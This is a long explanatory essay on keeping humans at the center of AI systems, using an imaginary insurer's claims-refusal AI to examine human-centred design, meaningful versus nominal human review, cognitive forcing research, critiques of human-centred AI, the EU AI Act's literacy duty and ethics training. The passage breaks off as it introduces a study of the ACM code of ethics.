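# Keeping humans at the center of AI systems: human-centred design, ethics training and what happens to human oversight in deployment

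## What organisations promise when they put humans at the center

Human-centred design starts from the people who use a system or are affected by it, and tests each version with them. Human-centred AI (HCAI) applies this method to artificial intelligence, aiming to extend what people can do and keep them in control. Companies and public bodies often say that humans stay at the center of their AI systems and that a person will oversee the decisions that matter. Human oversight covers any arrangement that lets people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system, so promising it can commit an organisation to a great deal or to very little.

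At an imaginary home insurer, an AI system reads each claim, compares it with the policy and recommends payment or refusal. The insurer pays small, clear claims without employee review. It sends every recommended refusal, about 600 a day, to a claims handler, and promises customers that a person makes every decision to refuse a claim.

The German insurer Allianz uses AI agents in Australia to process claims for food that spoils in a power cut. According to its page *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, "potential rejections are escalated to experienced claims handlers". On the same page, Allianz puts the customer "at the center of everything we do".

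### Three promises in one phrase

When an insurer says it puts humans at the center of its AI systems, a policyholder may expect a claims process that ordinary people can use. A consumer lawyer is more likely to expect someone to check the decisions, and the insurer's staff may think their jobs are safe. The insurer can keep any one of these promises while breaking the other two.

Suppose an insurer keeps only its promise of human-centred design. Its designers spend months with people whose kitchens have flooded, rewrite the claim form until anyone can finish it on a phone, and test the refusal letter until readers understand it. The insurer then dismisses its claims handlers and lets the software refuse claims alone, leaving customers with a system that is pleasant to use but has no human oversight.

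The insurer could instead keep only the oversight promise. Experienced handlers study each recommended refusal and reverse the bad ones, but nobody asked claimants what they needed, half of them still can't complete the form, and most of the department have lost their jobs to automatic payment. Or the insurer could keep only the jobs promise. It dismisses no one and moves its handlers into sales, but installs refusal software that no customer ever tried out.

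The one real link between the three is that oversight requires a minimum number of staff, because an insurer with no claims handlers cannot have a person make every refusal. That minimum can be low. In November 2025 Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance business, announced 1,500 to 1,800 job cuts, which the EU agency Eurofound recorded as affecting telephone staff and linked to AI. According to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026), the chief executive of the company, which has more than 22,000 employees, confirmed the range the following July. Allianz's oversight commitment concerned who decides a claim, and a smaller workforce can honour it, so the cuts did not breach it.

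### Where the language comes from

The design strand is the oldest. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes how engineers began to make machines suit operators after the Second World War, having previously relied on training operators to suit machines. A similar shift came in the 1980s, when personal computers reached non-experts and researchers such as Donald Norman argued for human-centred design. HCAI applies this approach to AI, which Xu says should augment people and not harm or replace them. Saying that AI should not replace people mixes a design goal with a promise about jobs.

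Talk of human control has a different source from talk of usability. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Article 36 was concerned with who decides to use lethal force.

On 8 April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which lists seven requirements for AI, starting with human agency and oversight. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed in May and was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It calls on everyone who develops or operates AI to respect "human-centred values", including labour rights, and to provide "capacity for human agency and oversight". Preparing for changes in the labour market appears in a separate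 part addressed to governments, so a company can adopt the OECD's principles in full without promising to keep anyone's job.

Company principles now use much the same words, and three insurers show the range:

- UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, states in *Making Health Care Work Smarter For Everyone* that "AI is not used to make clinical denials", and that a qualified medical professional reviews each one.
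- Zurich, in *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation*, promises a human in the loop for decisions with "material outcomes for the individual", such as those on coverage and claims.
- Allianz went further for the first version of its Australian system, Project Nemo. "By design, payout decisions are never automated", one of its executives said in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*.

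All three promises concern oversight, but none specifies how much time reviewers have or how often they disagree with the system. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms denied care without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025). A statement on a website can't prove or disprove these allegations.

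Specialists also disagree about what "human-centred" requires. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, condensed 81 definitions into 26 attributes and asked 120 practitioners and experts to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. "Human values" had the highest average, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, and its ratings varied more (a standard deviation of 1.45, against 1.08 for human values). Many people who build these systems could therefore call them human-centred in good faith while giving control a modest place. Research on methods is also limited. A scoping review, *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (2025), began with 1,035 studies and found 14 that met its criteria, of which three used human-centred design methods.

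### In the loop and on the loop

European law has its own tests of human involvement, but the clearest general definitions come from Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, and depend on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until the person has approved or decided that case. A human on the loop can step in, but the system runs by itself and its decisions go ahead otherwise. Software that acts only if someone approves has a human in the loop. If the software instead acts unless that person vetoes within thirty seconds, the human is on the loop, even if the screen looks nearly the same.

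The imaginary insurer's handlers are in the loop for refusals but at most on the loop for automatic payments, where they watch a dashboard and can halt the system if it starts paying for things it shouldn't.

Companies use the terms loosely. Allianz's oversight principle calls for a human in the loop, but says that "designated humans monitor its use and can intervene or correct outcomes", which describes a human on the loop. People are even less involved in its German pet insurance. According to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, 49.7% of those claims were processed without human involvement in 2025, and staff check samples. Sampling after payment can improve how the system treats later claims, but it comes too late for those already paid. That seems sensible for small vet's bills, since a mistaken payment costs the customer nothing, but it is much weaker oversight than "human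 in the loop" suggests.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Humanwashing* after this habit, by analogy with greenwashing. They want anyone who reads the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what that human can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

### Meaningful and nominal review

Whether human review is meaningful or nominal matters more than the person's position in the loop. Review is meaningful when the person has the time, information, skill and authority to reach a different result from the AI, and nominal when the person signs off but lacks at least one of these.

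Recent papers list much the same conditions, with some additions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists time, expertise, evidence, authority and incentives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes the overseer's willingness to act and the downsides of acting. Willingness is a fair addition, though it depends largely on what happens to people who overrule the machine, and therefore on how much authority they really have.

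Information is the easiest condition to overlook. In Project Nemo, as Allianz described it, seven AI agents handle a claim, and the last writes a summary of the others' decisions for the person who decides on payment. A handler who reads only that summary is checking the system using its own account of the claim. Allianz also trains staff to challenge AI recommendations and compares AI outputs with actual claim outcomes, which should help. A reviewer also needs to know how often the system is wrong, but that figure may not exist. Many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they deploy, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*.

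Suppose a reviewer at the imaginary insurer has ten seconds per claim. They are a trained handler, can open the whole file with one click, and may reverse any recommendation. Ten seconds is enough to notice that the policy number belongs to somebody else, but not to open the photographs and judge whether the ceiling was leaking before the storm. Access to the file and the skill to assess it won't change the result if the reviewer has no time to use them. The time limit also encourages the reviewer to agree with the system, because agreeing takes one click, while reversing a refusal means reading the file and writing down a reason. If that takes ten minutes, the reviewer falls sixty claims behind.

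Another reviewer might have an hour for each claim, the full file and twenty years of experience, but no power to overrule the system. They can add a comment, but the refusal goes out anyway. Their review is nominal even if they know exactly which refusals are wrong. The insurer could still claim to have a human in the loop if the software waits for the reviewer's click before it sends the letter. Baum and Laux likewise argue that having to click "approve" on every decision does not make someone an overseer if they do so without real judgement.

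An outright ban on overruling is an extreme case. In a milder one, reviewers may overrule, but each reversal counts against their productivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes beyond formal permission by requiring that "overriding carries no career cost under a throughput metric".

Both reviewers leave the same entry in the file, saying that a claims handler reviewed the refusal. An auditor who counts entries will conclude that the promise was kept 600 times a day. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes looking instead at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they could alter outcomes.

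### How a commitment weakens between the principle and the budget

Few organisations would announce that their human review is a formality, but a commitment to review can gradually become one through decisions by different people, each of which may look reasonable at the time.

Before the principle can be built into a system, somebody has to decide what its words cover. For the insurer's system, they have to decide whether offering 40% of the sum claimed counts as a refusal, and whether asking for documents until the customer gives up does too. An engineer may settle this while naming the fields in a database, without thinking of it as an ethical question. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 14 interviews with people who build and govern AI systems against human trafficking. Many held sincere ethical commitments, but their professions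 and institutions shaped which concerns they recognised as problems. Some concerns reached the finished system, while others were narrowed or put off. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field can't show how common this is, but they are evidence against the explanation that the people involved don't care.

Many organisations buy their AI, so they also have to uphold the commitment when they purchase it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software. High-level guidance on responsible AI was extensive, but the process required no planning document on human oversight and had no review gate for it. The same gap can arise when an insurer buys AI, because the supplier has little reason to build an override function or a log of reversals if the contract doesn't require them.

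An organisation can promise that "a person makes every refusal" and still give each file very little review. A handler who spends ten minutes on each file and reviews for seven hours gets through 42 a day, so 600 refusals a day require about fifteen handlers. At ten seconds each, one person could review all 600 in an hour and forty minutes, using one-sixtieth of the staff time.

In daily use, human-in-the-loop control is the strongest form of human oversight but also the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". A big storm could triple the insurer's queue within a day, while hiring and training a handler takes months. The same work lists countermeasures such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing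 a sample of agreements. All of these take time, which the insurer lacks after a storm.

The promise of human review may be hardest to keep in later budget rounds. Suppose that after a year the insurer's handlers have reversed 1% of recommended refusals, and someone in finance asks what their fifteen salaries are for. The low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that the handlers have stopped checking its recommendations. Unless the insurer finds out which refusals were wrong, it cannot tell which explanation is right, and the salaries are the only figure that everyone in the discussion trusts.

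The wording of a promise can also become weaker. In February 2025 Allianz wrote about a tool for motor and property claims and said that decisions on coverage and payouts "must be made by skilled professionals". That November it said that payout decisions in Project Nemo were never automated. By March 2026 it was giving a narrower assurance about the same Australian claims, that possible rejections go to experienced handlers. The latest wording commits Allianz to less, but the texts are partly about different products and do not prove that anyone's work changed.

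People who want to stop human oversight from weakening disagree about where to intervene. Advocates of human-centred design want systems that people can easily check and correct. One of them, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, has a framework that combines high automation with high human control. Those who favour ethics training start with managers and engineers, because they think decision-makers can't protect what they don't notice. Sceptics think incentives matter more, and that a claims handler whose bonus depends on closing claims will close them regardless of the system's design or the training. Others reject the premise that more review is better. They argue that if reviewers catch few errors, or add their own, an insurer might serve its customers better with fewer reviewers.

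## The case for design: high automation with high human control

The belief that an insurer must choose between automating its claims and keeping people in control of them owes much to a 1978 list of ten levels of automation by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, which puts a human in the loop. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts, which leaves the human on the loop. At level 10 it makes every decision without the person. Because the person has less say at each level as the computer does more, a manager who plans with the list will expect any increase in automation to reduce human control.

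In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that good design can often increase automation without reducing human control. By then the list of automation levels had spread widely, even into Shneiderman's own textbook, and the engineering society SAE had used the same single scale for its levels of self-driving. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people were taking the levels more seriously than expected.

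A phone camera combines high automation with high human control, which the list leaves out. The camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand. The photographer sees the picture before taking it, and can tap on a face if the camera has focused on a bush. Switching off all the automatic features would give most people worse photographs and no more control over them.

### A chart with two axes

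Shneiderman's chart plots automation along one axis and human control along the other. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to approve its deployment during a crash. A piano has low automation and high human control, because people play it for the pleasure of mastering it. Clocks and mousetraps have little of either. An elevator has a good deal of both, because passengers choose a floor and watch the display, the machinery handles the doors and brakes, and firefighters have an override.

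The far edges of the chart are dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why some cars will not start for a drunk driver and pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until the landing gear detects the ground.

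Shneiderman compares four ways to give a hospital patient morphine:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control.
- A more automated pump chooses doses from body sensors, which cannot detect how much pain the patient feels.
- A hand-held trigger lets patients dose themselves, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose.
- The preferred design keeps the trigger but uses software to adjust the dose to the patient and the disease, while a hospital control centre watches hundreds of pumps for failures.

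In the preferred design, the patient decides when the pain needs treating and the software works out how much morphine is safe. An insurer could divide its work the same way. Suppose a handler spends much of each ten-minute review opening files. Software could put the photographs, the weather record and the relevant policy clause side by side, and cut the review to four minutes without hiding anything. A handler could then review 105 files a day instead of 42, and six handlers could cover the refusals that previously needed fifteen. The insurer would automate more, and a handler would still properly review every refusal.

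This is a good argument against assuming a trade-off, but it doesn't show how often designers can avoid one. The chart has no units, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control as work still to be done. An insurer could put its system in the top right corner because handlers are allowed to reverse any refusal, while a handler with ten seconds per file would put the same system near the airbag. Shneiderman also leaves open how to keep people from losing skills they may need when automation fails, and how to keep them alert when they rarely have to act.

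Shneiderman adds three supports because he does not expect a good interface alone to keep a system safe. The first is technical practice, which includes audit trails, benchmark tests and continuing checks for bias. The second is a safety culture, which needs leaders who invite reports of problems and boards that review failures and near misses. The third is independent oversight by regulators, professional bodies, auditors and insurance companies, which compensate people for failures. An insurer that runs its own claims AI would need someone else to oversee that system.

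Shneiderman and Xu disagree about what role the software should have in such a system. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates and wants them to support people, who remain responsible. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator, provided that humans lead and keep final authority. What matters to a claims handler may be who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim, and the two largely agree on that.

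### Designing the claims screen

ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes a cycle in which designers study the context of use, set requirements, produce a design and test it with users, then return to whichever step the test has shown to be wrong. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (Winby and Xu, 2025) gives a version for AI systems that begins with interviews and maps of the existing workflow. It typically reaches a final design after two or three two-week rounds of prototyping and testing.

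For the claims screen, studying the context means sitting beside the handlers on an ordinary day and again after a storm. The designers might find that handlers look at the photographs first, that reversing a recommendation takes far longer than accepting it, and that supervisors see only the number of files closed. The designers should also interview people whose claims the insurer wrongly refused, because they have the most to lose from the screen even though they never use it.

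Requirements turn the findings into standards that a design can be tested against. For example, "Handlers should catch eight in ten wrong refusals, at the volume of claims that follows a storm" gives the designers a target and forces the insurer to say how many mistakes it will accept, whereas "Handlers should feel in control" is too vague to do either.

A first prototype can be a set of sketches. Several choices would give the handler real power to disagree:

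- The handler sees the evidence first and records a provisional decision before the AI's recommendation appears.
- Original photographs and documents open on the same screen, so that the handler does not depend on the AI's summary.
- Agreeing and reversing take the same number of clicks, and both need a one-line reason.
- A reversal takes effect without a supervisor's approval.
- The handler can move a difficult file out of the timed queue.
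- The refusal letter waits until the end of the day, in case the handler has second thoughts.

Delaying the letter applies one of Shneiderman's interface principles, that users should be able to undo their actions. The power to reverse a refusal and the power to take more time probably matter most. They are also the two powers a designer is least likely to be able to grant alone, because they affect the insurer's costs and chain of command.

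The screen should also tell handlers how often the AI is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting, one of which presented the AI's error rate in two ways. Emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy. "Wrong in one refusal in twenty" is therefore likely to be a more useful label than the equivalent "95% accurate".

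Many projects would go wrong in testing, because it is much easier to ask handlers whether they like the screen than to find out whether they catch mistakes. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category without telling the six participating radiologists. An insurer could do something similar with old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, and count how many wrong refusals the handlers caught, how many correct ones they overturned and how long they took. If handlers did well at forty files a day and badly at two hundred, the designers would have to revisit the requirements, and the insurer its staffing plan.

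### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking handlers for a decision before showing them the recommendation is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. Medicine and aviation used such devices before AI systems did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

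Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of the idea with AI. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing conditions, before seeing the suggestion, participants had to make their own decision, wait thirty seconds or click a button. Others worked without AI. The table shows the share of answers that picked the correct ingredient to remove.

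| Condition | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing function | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the rate at which people got the right answer, but those people still did much worse than participants who had no AI. Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference, perhaps because it led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. When the AI was right, people with a forcing function seem to have chosen correctly about 67% of the time, against 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately, although this is only a rough calculation from the published figures. Both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

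An insurer might accept that exchange, because overturning a sound refusal costs it some money, while missing a wrong one can leave a family under a leaking ceiling. The experiment does not show that handlers must decide first, because that design did not perform significantly better than the delay or the button. It also tested untrained people on a task with nothing at stake, in sessions that averaged fifteen minutes, and none of them had a queue of 600 files or had used the same screen for a year.

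Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They did particularly badly with people who scored low on "need for cognition", which measures how much someone enjoys hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a hint of this in their experiment. Forcing helped both low and high scorers spot the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. A screen that helps an insurer's handlers who enjoy hard thinking may therefore do little for the rest.

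Cognitive forcing has had disappointing results with doctors even without AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a standardised case with or without a debiasing exercise. The exercise did not improve accuracy, although the physicians who used it believed it worked.

That finding is awkward for a method that relies on asking users, and so is another result from the meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. An insurer that surveys its handlers and picks the screen with the highest satisfaction score may well pick the one that makes them worst at catching errors. Testing should therefore measure performance as well as opinion, as advocates of human-centred design can point out. But handlers who dislike a screen will also look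 for ways around it, perhaps by typing the same provisional decision into every file.

Making checking easy may be a more promising approach. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation, which suggests that they weigh the effort against the benefit. This favours the side-by-side evidence on the claims screen over a compulsory delay, because a handler who can compare a photograph with the policy in five seconds has little reason to skip the check.

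### Systems built with the people who use them

Working systems provide more evidence about whether people will accept a design than about whether they can correct it. Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. The system estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians helped shape the arrangement, in which a nurse on the hospital's rapid-response team monitors the scores and phones the emergency physician about patients at high risk, and the physician decides on treatment.

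Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the system in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They found that it was usable partly because nurses did work its designers had not fully planned, such as learning how and when to raise a risk score with a busy physician who outranked them. Their qualitative study examined how the system fitted into the hospital, so it could not establish how many lives the system saved or how often staff rightly overruled it.

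WeBuildAI involved its users earlier, in writing the rules. In the project, which they described in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build models of how they would allocate a donation. The system used the models to vote on where each donation should go, and showed the top recommendations to a member of staff. Lee and colleagues reported that participants thought the process was fairer, that the algorithm improved the distribution of food, and that building it exposed inconsistencies in earlier human decisions. They did not measure whether staff would catch a bad recommendation after a year of mostly good ones.

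Helping to design a system could make people less critical of it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of how ophthalmologists view remedies for bias, describes an earlier experiment on "customisation bias". People who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate. Handlers who helped to design the insurer's screen might trust it more for the same reason. The insurer can still involve them, but it should test the finished screen on some handlers who had no part in designing it.

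### Which humans are at the center?

Several critics think the trouble starts with the word "human". *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) compares an IBM definition, in which AI should "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities", with a European one that makes human values central. An insurer could meet IBM's definition with a tool that helps its claims handlers work faster but does nothing for the people whose claims they refuse.

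Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, examines 20 texts on HCAI using the work of the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that our idea of "the human" is a recent product of history and could have been different. Definitions of the human have often served to exclude people, so Ryan distrusts any programme that treats the meaning of "human" as obvious. Ryan also thinks that HCAI opposes a position nobody claims to hold, since nobody calls their own work "machine-centred", and that companies can endorse HCAI without doing much. Ryan further objects that advocates of HCAI trace harmful bias to human data, designers and interpretation, and then recommend more human control as the cure.

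Human review can still correct bias, despite Ryan's objection, because the person who checks a decision need not be the one who introduced the error, and can catch it if they judge the case independently. A handler who sees the AI's answer first may inherit its bias. Ryan's argument therefore counts against some forms of human control, but not all, and gives designers another reason to care about what the handler sees and when.

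*Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt for a different criticism. It finds five characteristics in how prominent HCAI texts describe people: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. These descriptions leave out political life, which Arendt considered essential to human existence. The omission matters in practice in insurance, where user tests can establish whether a claimant understands a refusal letter, but not whether the policy should cover floods or how much other customers should pay for that cover. Groups with different interests disagree on those questions, and whoever decides them needs some claim to legitimacy.

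Vicsek and Tóth (2023), in *Visions of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such disputes in 573 web texts from five university institutes devoted to human-centred AI, including one at Shneiderman's University of Maryland. They found that the institutes treated humanity as one group with shared needs in their definitions, and that the texts contained little about the poorer countries of the Global South. Of 3,862 coded passages, 420 concerned vulnerable groups and 16, all from Stanford, concerned capitalism. University web pages are partly advertising, and Stanford supplied 61% of the sample, so the counts are better evidence about how institutes present the field than about what designers do.

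A design team can answer much of this by replacing the vague "human-centred" with a description that names the people it means, such as "tested with night-shift handlers and with claimants who speak little English". Naming people also shows where their interests conflict. Handlers may want a screen that lets them finish on time, while claimants want someone to spend longer on their photographs. The method can show what each group needs, but it has no rule for choosing between them, so the insurer that pays for the design will usually choose.

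### Late consultation and limited budgets

Users often join a project after the important decisions have been made. An insurer that buys a finished system can ask its claims handlers about the layout, but the supplier has already decided what the AI recommends and what the log records. The people who build AI may not see this as a serious problem. In Pyae's survey, user involvement ranked in the third of four tiers of importance, below usability and human control.

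Advocates can fairly say that consulting users late violates their method, which begins with users. But if every disappointing project counts as a failure to apply the method properly, no project can count as evidence against it. A method that organisations rarely manage to follow also has a practical problem, even if it is sound in principle.

A harder objection is that staffing depends on budgets. The improved claims screen let six handlers do work that had needed fifteen. The insurer could keep all fifteen and give each difficult claim half an hour, keep six, or keep only two and return to hurried approvals. Designers don't make that choice, and a successful design may tempt the insurer to cut more staff than the design allows for.

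Winby and Xu's maturity model tries to deal with this by designing the whole organisation. At the first of its five levels, an organisation has little awareness of HCAI and starts AI projects without user input. Level 2 adds some interviews and basic usability tests, and level 3 makes user involvement and ethical review formal. By level 4 the organisation has written HCAI into its strategy and tracks it with metrics, and at level 5 HCAI is part of its culture. The model covers budgets, staff, roles and decision-making authority, which ordinary interface design does not. Winby and Xu acknowledge that this work may compete with "other pressing business priorities".

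Winby and Xu offer two case studies to show that their model works, and place both at level 2. At the Mayo Clinic, an AI system predicted how long appointments would last, and clinical teams could change its recommendations. Winby and Xu say that scheduling accuracy improved by 18%, but they describe no comparison group and do not report how often staff corrected a bad prediction. At IBM, an AI system estimated which employees might leave, and human resources staff could question its suggestions. They give no figures for this case. The sources they cite for the cases date from 2022 and 2023, before they published the model, so the cases look like earlier projects that they graded afterwards. Neither case shows that an organisation improved by following the model, and Winby and Xu report no study comparing organisations at different levels.

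The model's metrics would also make it hard to test how well the model supports human oversight. They include the percentage of people trained, the number of compliance checks, audit scores and user satisfaction. None of them measures how many wrong decisions reviewers catch, or whether reviewers still have enough time per case after a round of cuts. The metrics do include "time on task", but as a measure of usability, so a ten-second review could be counted as a sign of good design.

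## The case for ethics training, and what training has changed

The percentage of people trained, one of the metrics in Winby and Xu's model, is worth tracking only if training changes what people do. Supporters of ethics training expect it to make people notice an ethical problem, help them judge it well, strengthen their intention to put it right, and so lead them to act. The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into much the same four parts in the 1980s.

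At the imaginary insurer, a claims handler has to notice that the AI has misread a photograph, judge that the insurer owes the customer money, decide to reverse the refusal, and then do it while hundreds of other files wait. Each step loses some of the cases that got through the one before. Suppose that out of every 100 wrong refusals, handlers notice 50, judge 40 of those correctly, decide to reverse 30, and actually reverse 15, so that 85 customers don't get the money they are owed.

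A course that raised the number noticed from 50 to 80 would raise reversals to 24. If the insurer instead removed whatever stops handlers from carrying out their decisions, perhaps a productivity target, reversals would rise to 30. Doing both would bring them to 48. These figures are invented, but they show why a large improvement in noticing may lead to only a modest change in what happens to customers.

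### Who wants training, and what it contains

Ethics courses teach people about harms, duties and how to raise a concern, while AI literacy courses teach how AI systems work and how they fail. An insurance claims reviewer needs some of each, because caring about fairness won't help them notice that the software has mistaken a burst pipe for a flood.

The most powerful supporters of training are European legislators. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, describes AI literacy as crucial for making informed decisions about deploying AI. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) argues that staff who understand a system's limits are better at choosing suitable uses for it and avoiding misuse. Inside companies, the case usually comes from AI governance teams, who write the courses and try to persuade busy colleagues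 to take them seriously.

Velasco and colleagues sort the content by how much a person's job involves AI, with each group also learning what the previous group learns:

- Everyone in the organisation learns what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, and general risks such as fabricated output, bias and exposure of data.
- People who use AI in their work learn how their own systems fail, how to verify outputs, when to escalate a case, and what their legal and ethical duties are.
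- People who oversee high-risk systems learn to recognise malfunctions, bias and gradual changes in performance, and to know when and how to override the system. Their employer tests their competence and reviews it at least once a year.

The insurer's handlers need the training for overseers, whether or not the law classes their system as high-risk, but they may well not get it. According to Velasco and colleagues, corporate training mostly aims at productivity, so staff can become fluent at prompting an AI without learning to recognise when its output is misleading. A handler could learn to get a clear summary of a claim from the software without learning to question it.

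### What Article 4 now requires

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that provides or deploys AI systems, whatever the level of risk. It originally required them to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms, but it does not define "sufficient". The European Commission warned in 2025 guidance that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

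The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that duty on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union said it made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden, particularly on smaller enterprises.

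Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked what the insurer's handlers knew, but now it asks mainly what the insurer did to teach them. An insurer could therefore comply by providing a suitable course even if some handlers learned little from it. According to updated Commission guidance quoted in *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), national authorities can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, but organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of training. Separate provisions cover the people who oversee high-risk systems.

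Under the old duty, nobody had a validated way to measure whether employees had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy. Velasco and colleagues cite a systematic review that found researchers had built the existing tests for students and the general population. The European Commission has collected more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies, but Velasco and colleagues report that no published evidence shows any programme achieving what Article 4 called for. The amendment removed a standard that was hard to apply, but it also gave employers less reason to find out whether their courses work.

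Article 4 concerns what people know. It does not require anyone to give reviewers more time or the authority to overrule a system, so even full compliance would leave the later steps, from intention to action, to the employer.

### Getting sceptical staff to notice a problem

Ethics courses tend to attract people who already care about ethics. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who don't. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and talking to staff at a technology organisation whose governance team had produced templates, workflows and training modules and coached colleagues in using them.

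Many data scientists ignored the material. One filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the section on fairness. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible ethical concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspected that news coverage had led staff to associate AI ethics with race and gender, so those whose models involved neither saw no need to consider other ethical concerns. The researchers studied only one organisation and could not record the meetings, but their account fits a common complaint about compulsory courses, that people finish them without thinking the content applies to their own work.

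Nahar and colleagues then tried to make the harms harder to dismiss. They built a system that generates short stories about harm that a participant's own AI project could cause, and designed the stories to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. The AI postpones maintenance on the accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the one employee who depends on it gets stuck inside for hours.

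They tested these "sticky stories" on 29 practitioners, most with no prior commitment to responsible AI work. Those who saw the sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw plainer stories, and added five times as many new categories of harm. One participant concluded that human evaluators were "really important" and admitted that their team had not used any.

This is good evidence that sceptical people can notice more when the material concerns their own work. It is weaker evidence about what they do later. Nahar and colleagues describe the reflection they observed as an early sign of change, since a lasting shift might take years to confirm. A longer list of harms is also not always better. The system selects stories for severity and surprise, which could direct attention towards dramatic accidents and away from dull, frequent errors. An insurer could partly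 avoid this by using real cases of claims it wrongly refused, which would already be relevant to its staff, and by including ordinary mistakes alongside shocking ones.

### Whether a code of ethics improves judgment

Professional codes are meant to help people decide what to do once they have noticed a problem. They are also the easiest form of ethics training to provide, since an employer only has to tell staff to follow one. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing.

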